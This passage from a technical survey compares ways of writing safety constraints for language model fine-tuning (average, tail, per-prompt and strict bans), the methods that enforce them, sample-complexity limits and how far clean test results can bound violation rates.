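In the two-prompt example, a policy met a 5% limit on average harm even though 45% of its responses to the rare prompt were harmful. Several research groups have tried stricter limits that apply to each prompt, to each response or to the worst share of responses. For an ideal policy, these limits rule out failures that a limit on the average allows. Trained networks have come closer to meeting them, sometimes much closer, but still break them on test prompts.

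### Five kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety limit. Some apply to the total cost of a run and others to every step. In the response-level view a run has only one step, so the seven reduce to three: a limit on the average cost, a limit on the chance of a high cost, and a limit that every response must meet. Work on language models has added two more, a limit on the average cost of the worst responses and a limit on the average cost for each prompt.

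Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a cost of 0, 8% have a cost of 1 and 2% have a cost of 10. All the responses with a cost of 10 go to a single prompt, which makes up 4% of traffic and otherwise gets responses with a cost of 0.

| Constraint | Requirement | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The average cost is at most *d* | Average of 0.28 |
| Chance | At most a share α of responses cost more than *d* | 2% cost more than 1 |
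| Tail average | The worst share α of responses cost at most *d* on average | Average of 4.6 for the worst 5% |
| Per-prompt | For every prompt, the average cost is at most *d* | Average of 5 for the worst prompt |
| Almost-sure | Every response costs at most *d*, apart from events of probability zero | Highest cost of 10 |

The tail average is also known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

An almost-sure limit implies the other four at the same *d*, because no response has a cost above *d*. A per-prompt limit implies the expected limit, because the overall average cost is a weighted average of the prompts' averages. A tail-average limit on the worst 5% of responses also implies the expected limit, because their average cost is at least as high as the average over all responses. It implies the chance constraint too, because if more than 5% of responses had costs above *d*, all of the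 worst 5% would, and so would their average.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that costs can average at most μ while a share α of them exceed a threshold τ, whenever ατ is less than μ. With an average limit of 0.05, for example, 40% of costs can be 0.12 if the rest are zero. A chance constraint doesn't imply an expected-cost constraint, because it ignores how large the violations are. If the 2% of responses in the table had a cost of 1,000 instead of 10, the chance of a cost above 1 would still be 2%.

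Per-prompt and tail-average limits detect different problems. If every prompt gets a response with a cost of 10 once in 200 tries and a cost of 0 otherwise, each prompt's average cost is only 0.05, but the worst 5% of responses average 1. Conversely, a prompt that makes up one in 10,000 requests and always gets a response with a cost of 10 adds only 0.02 to the average over the worst 5%.

If every harmful response scores 1 and every harmless one scores 0, a chance constraint and a limit on the tail average both become limits on the overall average. For example, limiting the average over the worst 5% of responses to 0.05 means that at most 0.25% of all responses can be harmful. By the earlier argument about shares of traffic, this restricts at most 399 individual prompts, compared with 19 for a 5% limit on the overall average. Limiting the tail average is therefore mainly useful when some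 harms are much worse than others, and it does little for rare prompts.

Chance constraints are hard to handle directly when costs build up over many steps. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which works because the chance of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number of violations. If a model writes 0.05 harmful sentences per response on average, at most 5% of its responses contain one. The true share could be much lower, since harmful sentences probably cluster.

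### Removing the credit for safe responses

Safety compensation, in which negative costs offset positive ones, can hide an unsafe response. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* gives an example of two prompts whose responses have costs of −10 and +5. The average cost of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

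The paper's method, RePO, replaces the cost *c* with max(*c*, 0), so the two responses count as 0 and 5 and their average is 2.5. The rectified cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if practically every response has a cost of zero or less. A ban on unsafe responses therefore becomes a condition on one average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),0)\big]=0.$$

If costs are only ever 0 or 1, rectifying them changes nothing, and the strictness comes entirely from setting the limit to zero.

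During training, RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains the model on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The multiplier λ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost and never falls.

One experiment started from prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so its constraint was already met. Late in training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few out of 128 under RePO.

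The main tests measured the share of safe responses. The cost model that had guided training judged one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o judged another:

| Model and judge | Before | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4o | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4o | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

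Safe RLHF's version of Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses 9% of the time, even though its average cost was −12.5, far below the limit of zero. RePO did better in every row but didn't fully enforce the ban. The ban covers only prompts in the dataset, and 4% to 9% of responses to similar prompts broke it when scored by the same cost model.

### Why a ban needs an unlimited penalty

The RePO paper proves that the ban is equivalent to

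$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{-\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

This quantity is minimised over the policy π and maximised over λ. If a policy's average rectified cost is zero, λ has no effect. If the average is 0.001, increasing λ raises the total without limit, so that policy can't be the minimiser. The argument fails if λ has a maximum. With a cap of 15, the penalty for an average of 0.001 is at most 0.015, and the harmful responses may add more reward than that.

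With a KL penalty, the best policy at any finite λ can still write the harmful responses that the reference model can produce. In the four-response example, a λ of 15 would give *bb* a probability of about one in 1.8 million.

RePO capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B, but the cap alone probably doesn't explain failure rates of several percent. The training program also differs from the theorem by dividing the whole objective for unsafe responses by 1 + λ. The weight on their cost is then λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.94 when λ is 15 and never exceeds 1. So even without a cap, the program wouldn't apply the unlimited penalty the theorem requires.

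In practice, a developer might accept a tiny violation rate instead of zero. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, calculate a penalty that is large enough. If each unsafe response incurs a fixed penalty *C*, the ideal policy's violation rate is at most ε on every prompt whenever

$$C\;\ge\; r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and the reference model writes a safe response with probability at least δ on every prompt. The last term grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

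If the harmless responses in the two-prompt example have a reward of 0, the rewards span 6 points. With δ = 0.5 and β = 1, a violation rate of 5% then requires a penalty of 8.94, the same multiplier that the rare prompt needed on its own. Applying it to both prompts gives violation rates of 5% on the rare prompt and 0.04% on the common one. A single penalty can therefore enforce a per-prompt limit if it is high enough for the most difficult prompt.

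For the ideal policy, this result covers prompts that never appeared in training, but it depends on δ. A user might find wording that makes the reference model comply with a harmful request almost every time. If that reduced δ from 0.5 to one in a million, the required penalty would rise by 13.8β. A larger problem is that a real network is trained on only some prompts and may behave quite differently from the ideal policy on the rest. An ordinary network also gives every token some probability, so it can't meet an almost-sure ban unless the sampling program removes the tokens that lead to harmful text.

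### Putting the ban into the comparisons

SafeDPO starts from a ban on unsafe responses and treats the reward of each one as minus infinity, without using a numerical penalty during training. The best policy is then the usual RLHF policy with the unsafe responses removed.

To train towards this policy, Kim and colleagues edit a dataset in which people have compared pairs of responses for helpfulness and labelled each response safe or unsafe. They keep a pair unchanged if the preferred response is safe, reverse the preference if only the preferred response is unsafe, and discard the pair if both are unsafe. They can then run ordinary DPO on the edited data without a cost model or multiplier.

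Kim and colleagues prove that the edited comparisons give the same training objective as comparisons based on the ideal reward. Under that objective, the gap between a safe response and an unsafe one should be infinite, but training a real network can only widen the gap, never make it infinite. An optional margin requires a wider gap from the start. It doesn't change the theoretical optimum, because an infinite gap stays infinite when a finite number is added.

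The data are a more serious limitation, because DPO learns from the responses in its comparisons, about 27,000 pairs in this case. If none of the pairs contained *bb*, the loss would be the same whatever probability the model gave *bb*. Any reduction in harmful responses that are absent from the pairs has to come from the network generalising.

SafeDPO's safety largely generalised to test prompts from the same dataset. A cost model rated about 97% of its responses harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. Five human annotators, who judged two responses to each of 100 questions, gave it a lower safety score of 0.943, barely above the 0.932 for Safe RLHF.

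Reversing the preferences mattered more than removing bad examples. SafeDPO gave harmless responses to all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, while a model trained only on pairs whose preferred response was already safe did so for 26.5% of them.

### One multiplier for each training example

In the earlier two-prompt calculation, holding each prompt to exactly 5% required two different multipliers. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this idea to supervised fine-tuning by giving every training example its own multiplier. In the paper's safety experiment, the probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for each unsafe prompt and below another for each harmless prompt. Within these limits, the model stays as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe model.

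The program raises an example's multiplier when the model violates that example's constraint. It also adds a penalty on the square of the violation, because the usual theory of multipliers assumes a convex problem and training a network is nonconvex. Since some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, an optional version lets each example exceed its limit by a learned amount *u*, with a penalty proportional to *u*², so one bad label doesn't distort the whole model.

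Hounie and colleagues compared separate multipliers with a single multiplier for the average. On test data for the safety task, the worst 5% of constraint values averaged 0.09 with separate multipliers and 0.31 with one. On a task that ranks search results, the figures were 2.4 and 120. Tightening the average limit on the ranking task didn't eliminate the large violations. The resulting model met the constraint by a wide margin on easy examples but still failed on hard ones.

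A seven-billion-parameter language model trained with separate multipliers refused every harmful prompt in one held-out test. On a second set of prompts, a cost model classified 96% of the language model's responses as harmless.

The constraint applies to each prompt but not to each response. If the threshold for refusing is 0.9, a model that meets it on every prompt can still write something harmful 10% of the time. New prompts have no multipliers, and Hounie and colleagues rely on experiments, not a proven bound, to show how far performance on new prompts differs from performance on the training data.

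Their comparison with SafeDPO also shows how much the results depend on the training setup. In two of their SafeDPO settings, a cost model rated 45% and 47% of responses harmless, whereas Kim and colleagues report 97%. The two groups used different starting models and training data.

### Limits on the worst share of responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses the tail average as a training objective but sets no limit on it. Training begins with all the responses in each batch, so that the model also learns from successes, then gradually drops the better ones until only those with the lowest rewards remain.

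In one task, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. After training to minimise the worst costs, its average sentiment score on the most negative openings was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. The larger GPT-J also improved, from −1.51 to −1.11. Both models became slightly worse at predicting positive reviews written by people. This training can reduce severe failures, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

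*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. Its average cost and every tail average would then be no higher than the reference model's. But this requirement is relative, so it is easy to meet when the reference model is dangerous.

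The method, called RAD, trains with a weaker condition:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

A share *q* of responses have a cost of at most *Q*(*q*), and κ is the required improvement. The formula adds up the new model's reductions in cost across *q* and ignores any increases. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of 20 and half have a cost of 30, while half of the new model's have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 100. The cost of the lower half falls by 20, which contributes 10 to the integral, so the new model meets the condition for κ = 10. Yet its average cost has doubled from 25 to 50, and its highest cost has risen from 30 to 100.

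Chittepu and colleagues prove that the new model's average cost falls by at least κ if no part of the distribution gets worse. Weighting high costs more heavily gives the same result for tail averages. They report that the parts that get worse typically shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

Even full dominance wouldn't protect individual prompts, because the cost distribution combines all prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the reference model's responses always have a cost of 0 on the first and 10 on the second. A model that swapped these costs would have the same overall distribution, but users of the first prompt would be much worse off.

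In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated 55% of responses safe before constrained training and 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% when it weighted only the highest costs and 92% when it weighted all costs equally, so its gain over Safe RLHF seems to come from emphasising the highest costs. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini judged the RAD model that weighted only the highest costs less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. These rates varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so there was no clear difference. Some of the smoother weightings, which emphasise high costs but don't ignore the others, had larger leads over Safe RLHF.

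### Limits on how often safety gets worse

The chance constraint of Entesari and Fazlyab is meant to preserve a model's existing safety while a developer fine-tunes it for something else. They start with 5,000 prompts that each have a recorded safe answer. For example *i*, let Δ*ᵢ* be the drop in the logarithm of that answer's probability since fine-tuning began. The constraint is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\Delta_i>\tau\}\;\le\;\alpha,$$

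where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With their settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the probability of the safe answer may fall by more than about 10% on at most 5% of the examples.

The indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so it gives no useful gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with the ramp max(1 + 10(Δ*ᵢ* − τ), 0), which is never below the indicator, so meeting the limit with the ramp guarantees meeting it with the indicator. With τ = 0.1, the ramp simplifies to 10 × max(Δ*ᵢ*, 0), and the constraint requires the average of max(Δ*ᵢ*, 0) to be at most 0.005. In these experiments, the chance constraint therefore works as a strict limit on a rectified average, much like RePO's but slightly above zero.

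At each step, the program checks whether the planned change to the weights would bring the model too close to the limit too quickly. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. With exact calculations and infinitely small steps, a model that starts within the limit would never leave it. In real training, the program estimates the constraint from 10 examples at a time, and the resulting errors can lead to violations.

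In the hardest tests, half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful prompts and responses. A classifier checked the models' responses to 700 other harmful prompts. For Qwen-3.5-4B, it flagged 35% of responses before fine-tuning, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 36% after fine-tuning with the constraint. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79%, 89% and 79%. The constraint thus preserved each model's starting level of safety almost exactly, even when that level was poor. The preparatory safety training had made Llama less safe, as the classifier had flagged 55% of the original model's responses.

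The constraint also applies to the probability of recorded safe answers, while users care about what the model actually writes. A recorded answer of 100 words might have a probability of one in a trillion, so the model's other responses could change a lot even if that probability stays steady. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses instead, but leave this to future work.

### What strictness costs

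In the four-response example, the best achievable score, meaning reward minus the KL penalty, is 3.05 with no limit, 2.25 with a 5% limit and 2.02 with a complete ban. Reducing *bb* from 64% to 5% therefore lowers the score by 0.80, and removing the rest lowers it by another 0.23. A ban has no effect on prompts that can't lead to harmful responses.

Trained models do become more cautious on such prompts. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. The SafeDPO model fully or partly refused 12.4% of them, compared with 3.2% for the Safe RLHF model. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher refusal rate to the hard constraint. But a hard constraint applied exactly, with correct labels, wouldn't block answers to harmless prompts. The more direct cause is probably that the network can't reliably distinguish harmless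 prompts from similar-looking harmful ones, so a strict method pushes it to refuse both.

A model trained under stricter limits isn't always less helpful than one trained under a limit on the average. Human annotators gave SafeDPO a helpfulness score of 0.499 and Safe RLHF 0.497, while the model before safety training scored 0.868. Many of the questions were unsafe, so part of the drop is intended. RePO raised Alpaca-7B's average reward by 1.01, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. In tests by Hounie and colleagues, refusing every harmful prompt reduced the model's win rate on ordinary instructions by 5% with separate multipliers and by 9% with average constraints. Their method explicitly limits refusals of harmless prompts, which may explain part of this advantage.

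RAD's results depended on how it weighted costs. The version that used only the highest costs won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF, while several smoother weightings roughly matched Safe RLHF.

The chance constraint greatly reduced accuracy when the new task was hard to learn. Qwen-3.5-4B solved 17% of the mathematics problems before fine-tuning, 63% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27% after fine-tuning with the constraint. On a simple task, deciding whether a film review was positive, the constraint reduced accuracy only from 97% to 96%.

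## The number of prefixes and what sampling can establish

The experiments described so far trained models on thousands or tens of thousands of prompts. The number of possible prefixes is finite but so large that no training run or test will reach more than a tiny fraction of them. Sampling can still estimate an average over all of them, but a claim about every prefix needs further assumptions.

### Counting the prefixes

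A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*^*T* different sequences of *T* tokens. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, including all shorter sequences increases the count by less than 0.001%.

Zekri and colleagues did this calculation for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and found about 10^9632 possible transitions from one text to the next. GPT-3's training data contained 5 × 10^11 tokens, so even if every token had shown a different transition, training would have covered only about one in 10^9620 of them.

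Vocabularies and context windows have since grown. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and a window of 1,048,576 tokens, which gives about 10^5,456,915 possible full windows. Printing that number at 3,000 digits a page would take about 1,800 pages.

The number of possible prefixes is unmanageable even for very short texts. A training set of a hundred trillion tokens could contain at most 2.4% of the four quadrillion possible three-token sequences. There are about 10^83 possible sequences of 16 tokens, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

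### The general sample bounds

The theory of constrained Markov decision processes includes theorems about how much experience an algorithm needs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study an algorithm that doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn them by running the process repeatedly from the start. They prove that roughly this many runs are enough:

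$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if small violations are allowed},\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if none are.}$$

The formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The symbols mean the following:

- *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions.
- *H* is the number of steps in a run. Each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1.
- ε is the allowed error. The learned policy's expected reward may be up to ε below the best possible. In the first formula, its expected cost may also exceed the limit by up to ε.
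- ζ is the furthest that any policy's expected cost can lie below the limit.

"No violations" refers only to the expected cost, not to individual runs.

The heater from the first section has two states, two actions and 24 steps a day. Its limit is eight units of electricity, and never switching it on uses none, so ζ = 8. With ε = 1, the first formula gives 55,296 days (about 151 years) and the second gives 497,664 days (about 1,363 years). A household would learn much faster, because the bounds also cover the hardest cases, including processes whose transition probabilities change at every step.

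The first formula matches the known minimum for problems with no constraint, so a limit on average cost adds no real difficulty if the policy may exceed it slightly. Allowing no excess is harder, and the second formula has the same form as the minimum that Vaswani and colleagues proved for a discounted version of the problem. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives bounds that grow in proportion to the number of constraints when small violations are allowed, and to the cube of that number when they are not. Five constraints therefore multiply the bounds by 5 and 125, although nobody has shown that an algorithm needs that many samples.

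For responses of ten tokens, *S* × *A* is about 10^52. Suppose ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.05 and a refusal has zero cost, so that ζ = 0.05. The formulas then require about 10^59 responses if small violations are allowed and 4 × 10^63 if they are not. At ChatGPT's 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, collecting the smaller number of responses would take about 10^47 years.

### Known transitions, unknown costs

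The figure of 10^59 doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because the samples in this calculation serve to learn the transitions, which are already known for text. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that knowing the transitions makes the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit (the response-level view).

But the theorems also assume that the algorithm already knows the reward and cost of every action in every state. Vaswani and colleagues justify this on the grounds that rewards are easier to learn than transitions. That is reasonable in most problems, where the reward for an action is one number and its transitions are a probability distribution. With text, the algorithm already knows the transitions but not the costs. Each complete response has its own cost, and there are about 10^52 responses of ten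 tokens.

If these costs can be arbitrary, testing some responses cannot establish that an untested one is harmless. Suppose a developer in the four-response example has tested *aa*, *ab* and *ba* and found all three harmless. A cost function under which *bb* is harmless and one under which it is harmful both fit these results perfectly, so no analysis of the results can show which is correct.

One way around this is to forbid untested responses. A bank could limit its chatbot to choosing among 500 replies reviewed by its staff. The chatbot would then never write a harmful reply of its own, but it might still choose the wrong one, and it would lose most of what makes a language model useful.

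Even if a program could score any response instantly, training would still have to find the good ones. Foster and colleagues say that without further assumptions, an algorithm can't learn a nearly optimal policy unless it goes through every possible response.

### How much of the tree a model uses

Another objection is that a model would practically never write most of these sequences. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many choices a model really has, using the branching factor

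$$B=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1N\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\ln \pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big),$$

where *N* is the length of the response. A model that always picks evenly among three tokens has *B* = 3. The effective number of responses is *B*^*N*, which can be far smaller than *V*^*N*.

In tests of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, the versions fine-tuned as assistants had branching factors two to five times lower than the base models. At the start of a response, the difference was sometimes as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the assistant, and the factor usually fell as the response went on. If *B* were 1.2 throughout, a prompt would have about 83 million effective responses of 100 tokens, compared with about 10^520 possible ones. For 500 tokens, the effective number would be about 4 × 10^39, which is still far too many to check.

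The effective number also barely reflects rare responses. Suppose a model gives one harmless response 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among a million harmful ones. Its effective number of responses is 1.02, although one response in a thousand is harmful. Yang and colleagues also discarded the least likely tokens at each sampling step, so their measurements exclude the rarest text. They found that inserting unexpected text raises the branching factor again, so a low value on ordinary prompts may not hold on strange ones.

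Theorems that rely on low branching can have the same gap. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies how many examples a model needs to learn a new word. The number depends on how many existing tokens the word resembles and, for longer contexts, on the effective branching of the language instead of the full *V*^*T*. The proof assumes that each next-token probability is either zero or at least some fixed number *c*. If *c* = 0.001, the theorem doesn't cover a token with probability 0.0001, which a safety guarantee has to cover.

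### What features and coverage provide

Networks generalise, so a developer doesn't have to learn each response's cost separately. Foster and colleagues study a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of *k* features of the prompt and response, so an algorithm has to learn only *k* weights. They cite an algorithm that needs about *k*²/ε² scored responses, however many responses are possible. With *k* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million, ignoring logarithmic factors, which a company could conceivably collect.

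The four-response example shows how this assumption can succeed for rewards but fail for costs. The two features are whether the first token is *b* and whether the second token is *b*. The rewards of *aa*, *ab* and *ba* are 1, 2 and 3, so a *b* in second place adds 1 and a *b* in first place adds 2. The predicted reward of *bb* is therefore 4, which is correct. The costs of the same three responses are all 0, so the predicted cost of *bb* is also 0, but the true cost is 1. Only the combination of the two tokens is harmful, and the features don't include combinations. The model fits all three tested responses perfectly, so the tests don't reveal the error. A larger set of features would solve this case, but the developer would have to know which combinations to include.

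Generalisation reduces the number of responses that somebody has to score. The algorithm still has to find good responses in the first place, and how hard this is depends on the reference model. Foster and colleagues measure it by the coverage coefficient

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π\* is the best policy with a KL penalty. It is roughly the number of responses that someone must draw from the reference model before a good one turns up by chance. In the four-response example with a 5% limit, the ratio is largest for *ba*, at 0.632/0.25, or about 2.5. The coefficient can never exceed e^(*R*/β), where *R* is the range of the rewards. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.05, this maximum is about 485 million.

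Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage makes learning slow. In their construction, a single prompt has one hidden response with a high reward, and the reference model rarely writes it. An algorithm must either search through possible weights in time exponential in the number of features, keep sampling until the response appears, or score at least an eighth of all possible responses. They also give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient, so the problem is manageable when the reference model has good coverage.

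There is some reason to expect ordinary training to give good coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding measure called the coverage profile, which is the chance that a response drawn from one distribution is at least *N* times less likely under a model than under that distribution. It proves that next-token training can improve this measure faster than it improves the model's average accuracy, and without the measure getting worse for longer texts.

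Their simplest example has two outcomes, one very rare. If the rare outcome never appears in the training data, the fitted model gives it probability zero. The KL divergence from the data is then infinite, but the model still covers nearly everything that happens. For someone looking for a correct proof, missing a rare outcome hardly matters, because other proofs will do. In a safety problem, the rare outcome may be the harmful response, and a model can have excellent coverage even if no one has ever seen that response.

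Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate coverage in general, because the true probabilities of the training text are unknown. In fine-tuning, however, a developer can compute any response's probability under both the trained model and the reference model, so sampling can estimate the coverage profile. Sampling can't establish the coverage coefficient, which is a maximum over all prompts and responses and can depend on a pair that never appears in the sample.

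### Prefixes that training rarely reaches

Whether training on common prefixes generalises to rare ones is an empirical question, and early safety training generalised poorly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on harmful requests. The next-token probabilities differed mainly at the first few tokens of the response. Later in a harmful response, the trained models behaved much like the base models.

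Most of the observed safe behavior came from the opening words of the responses. The trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no safety training.

The exact solution of the constrained problem doesn't have this weakness. In the four-response example, the limit reduces the chance of a second *b* after the first from 0.73 to 0.073, and the same formula applies after every prefix, however rare. But a trained network's behavior after a rare prefix barely affects its overall rate of harmful responses. If it reaches a certain prefix once in a million responses, even the worst behavior from there raises that rate by at most one in a million. A training run of 100,000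 responses would have only about a 10% chance of reaching that prefix even once. Qi and colleagues give the same explanation for RLHF, which scores responses the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always starts with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what it would write after a different start.

Training on written examples of refusals has a related problem. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, note that a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. If the model gives the next token a probability of *p*, training on that token pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, so a token with probability 0.01 gets 99 times the push of one with probability 0.99. Because the later tokens of a refusal are already likely, most of the learning happens at the start.

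Lyu and colleagues prove this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that later tokens become almost certain. When they measured two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the push is still half its maximum. The theorem probably explains why the signal weakens, but it weakens less in practice than under the theorem's assumption.

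Developers can counter this by training on prefixes that the model wouldn't reach by itself. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a response starts badly and then turns into a refusal. Training on these examples changed the model's behavior at later tokens and made it more robust to several known ways of getting around safety training.

Later methods have lowered the probability of unsafe responses further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages reduced the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the baseline method. A typical unsafe token at these positions became about 8,100 times less likely than before safety training, compared with 27 times for the baseline.

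Models that reason before they answer show a different pattern. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), safety training changed the model's probabilities throughout its reasoning and answer on safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation before deciding how to respond. Training changed this model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the changes faded afterward. Even this model's safety therefore depends heavily on the text near the decision.

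Deeper changes don't remove every failure. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that models trained to reason about safety before answering still gave some unsafe responses, and that in those cases their internal representations remained close to the base model's. All these measurements are averages over test prompts, so they can show that training affects behavior further into a response, but not that it affects behavior after every prefix.

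### What a clean test establishes

A developer can avoid counting prefixes by making a claim only about the overall violation rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent samples contain no violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 20 is about 3. After *n* clean samples, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 3/*n*.

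| Clean samples | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Each sample here is a whole conversation. The formula does not depend on vocabulary size or text length, so the rule works as well for long conversations as for short ones. For 4,000 clean samples it gives a bound of 0.075%, much tighter than the 1.9 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the fact that the measured rate is zero.

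A million conversations without a violation are still compatible with a rate of 3,000 violations per billion. Ruling out a rate above one per billion takes three billion clean samples. A single violation in the test raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. These bounds hold only if the test detects every violation, which a learned cost model may not do, and if the samples come from the same mix of conversations as real use.

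The result applies to the mix as a whole. To make a claim about particular prompts, a developer has to sample responses to each one. For example, 1,000 clean responses to each of 1,000 prompts would show with 95% confidence that none of those prompts has a violation rate above about 1%. This bound is higher than 0.3% because it has to hold for all 1,000 prompts at once. It could be useful for a service with a fixed menu of questions, but it requires a million responses and covers only those 1,000 prompts.

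Repeated testing weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that each have a violation rate of exactly 3/*n*, tests them all and releases one that passes. Each model has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The same problem is harder to notice when a developer keeps adjusting one model until it does well on a fixed set of prompts.

### Releasing a model only if it passes

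High-Confidence Safe RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, guards against this by splitting the prompts before training. In one experiment they used 72,000 for training and kept 4,000 for a final test. Training never uses the held-out prompts, so it can't adapt the model to them.

Training follows the Safe RLHF loop but with a stricter constraint. Instead of requiring the average cost to be at most the limit *d*, it requires

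$$\hat c+K\hat s\le d,$$

where *ĉ* is the average cost of the sampled responses, *ŝ* is their standard deviation and *K* is a safety factor. *K* is larger when the batches or the final test are small, and when the developer wants more confidence. The program checks the constraint many times during training, so a model can appear to meet it by luck. Chittepu and colleagues therefore make *K* larger than a single check would require.

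With batches of 64 responses, a test of 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1 (an accepted failure rate of 10%), the formula gives *K* ≈ 0.69. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average cost during training has to be about 3.4 below the limit.

The final test is less demanding. The program calculates the upper bound

$$U=\hat c_{\text{test}}+t\,\frac{\hat s_{\text{test}}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of test prompts and *t* is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. With the same standard deviation and 4,000 prompts, the second term is 0.10. For a limit of zero, a model with an average test cost of −0.20 passes, because the bound is −0.10. A model with an average of −0.05 doesn't pass, and the program returns "No Solution Found", although that model may well be within the limit.

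The program can release a model whose true average is above the limit only if the calculated bound is below the limit. The bound is then below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ.

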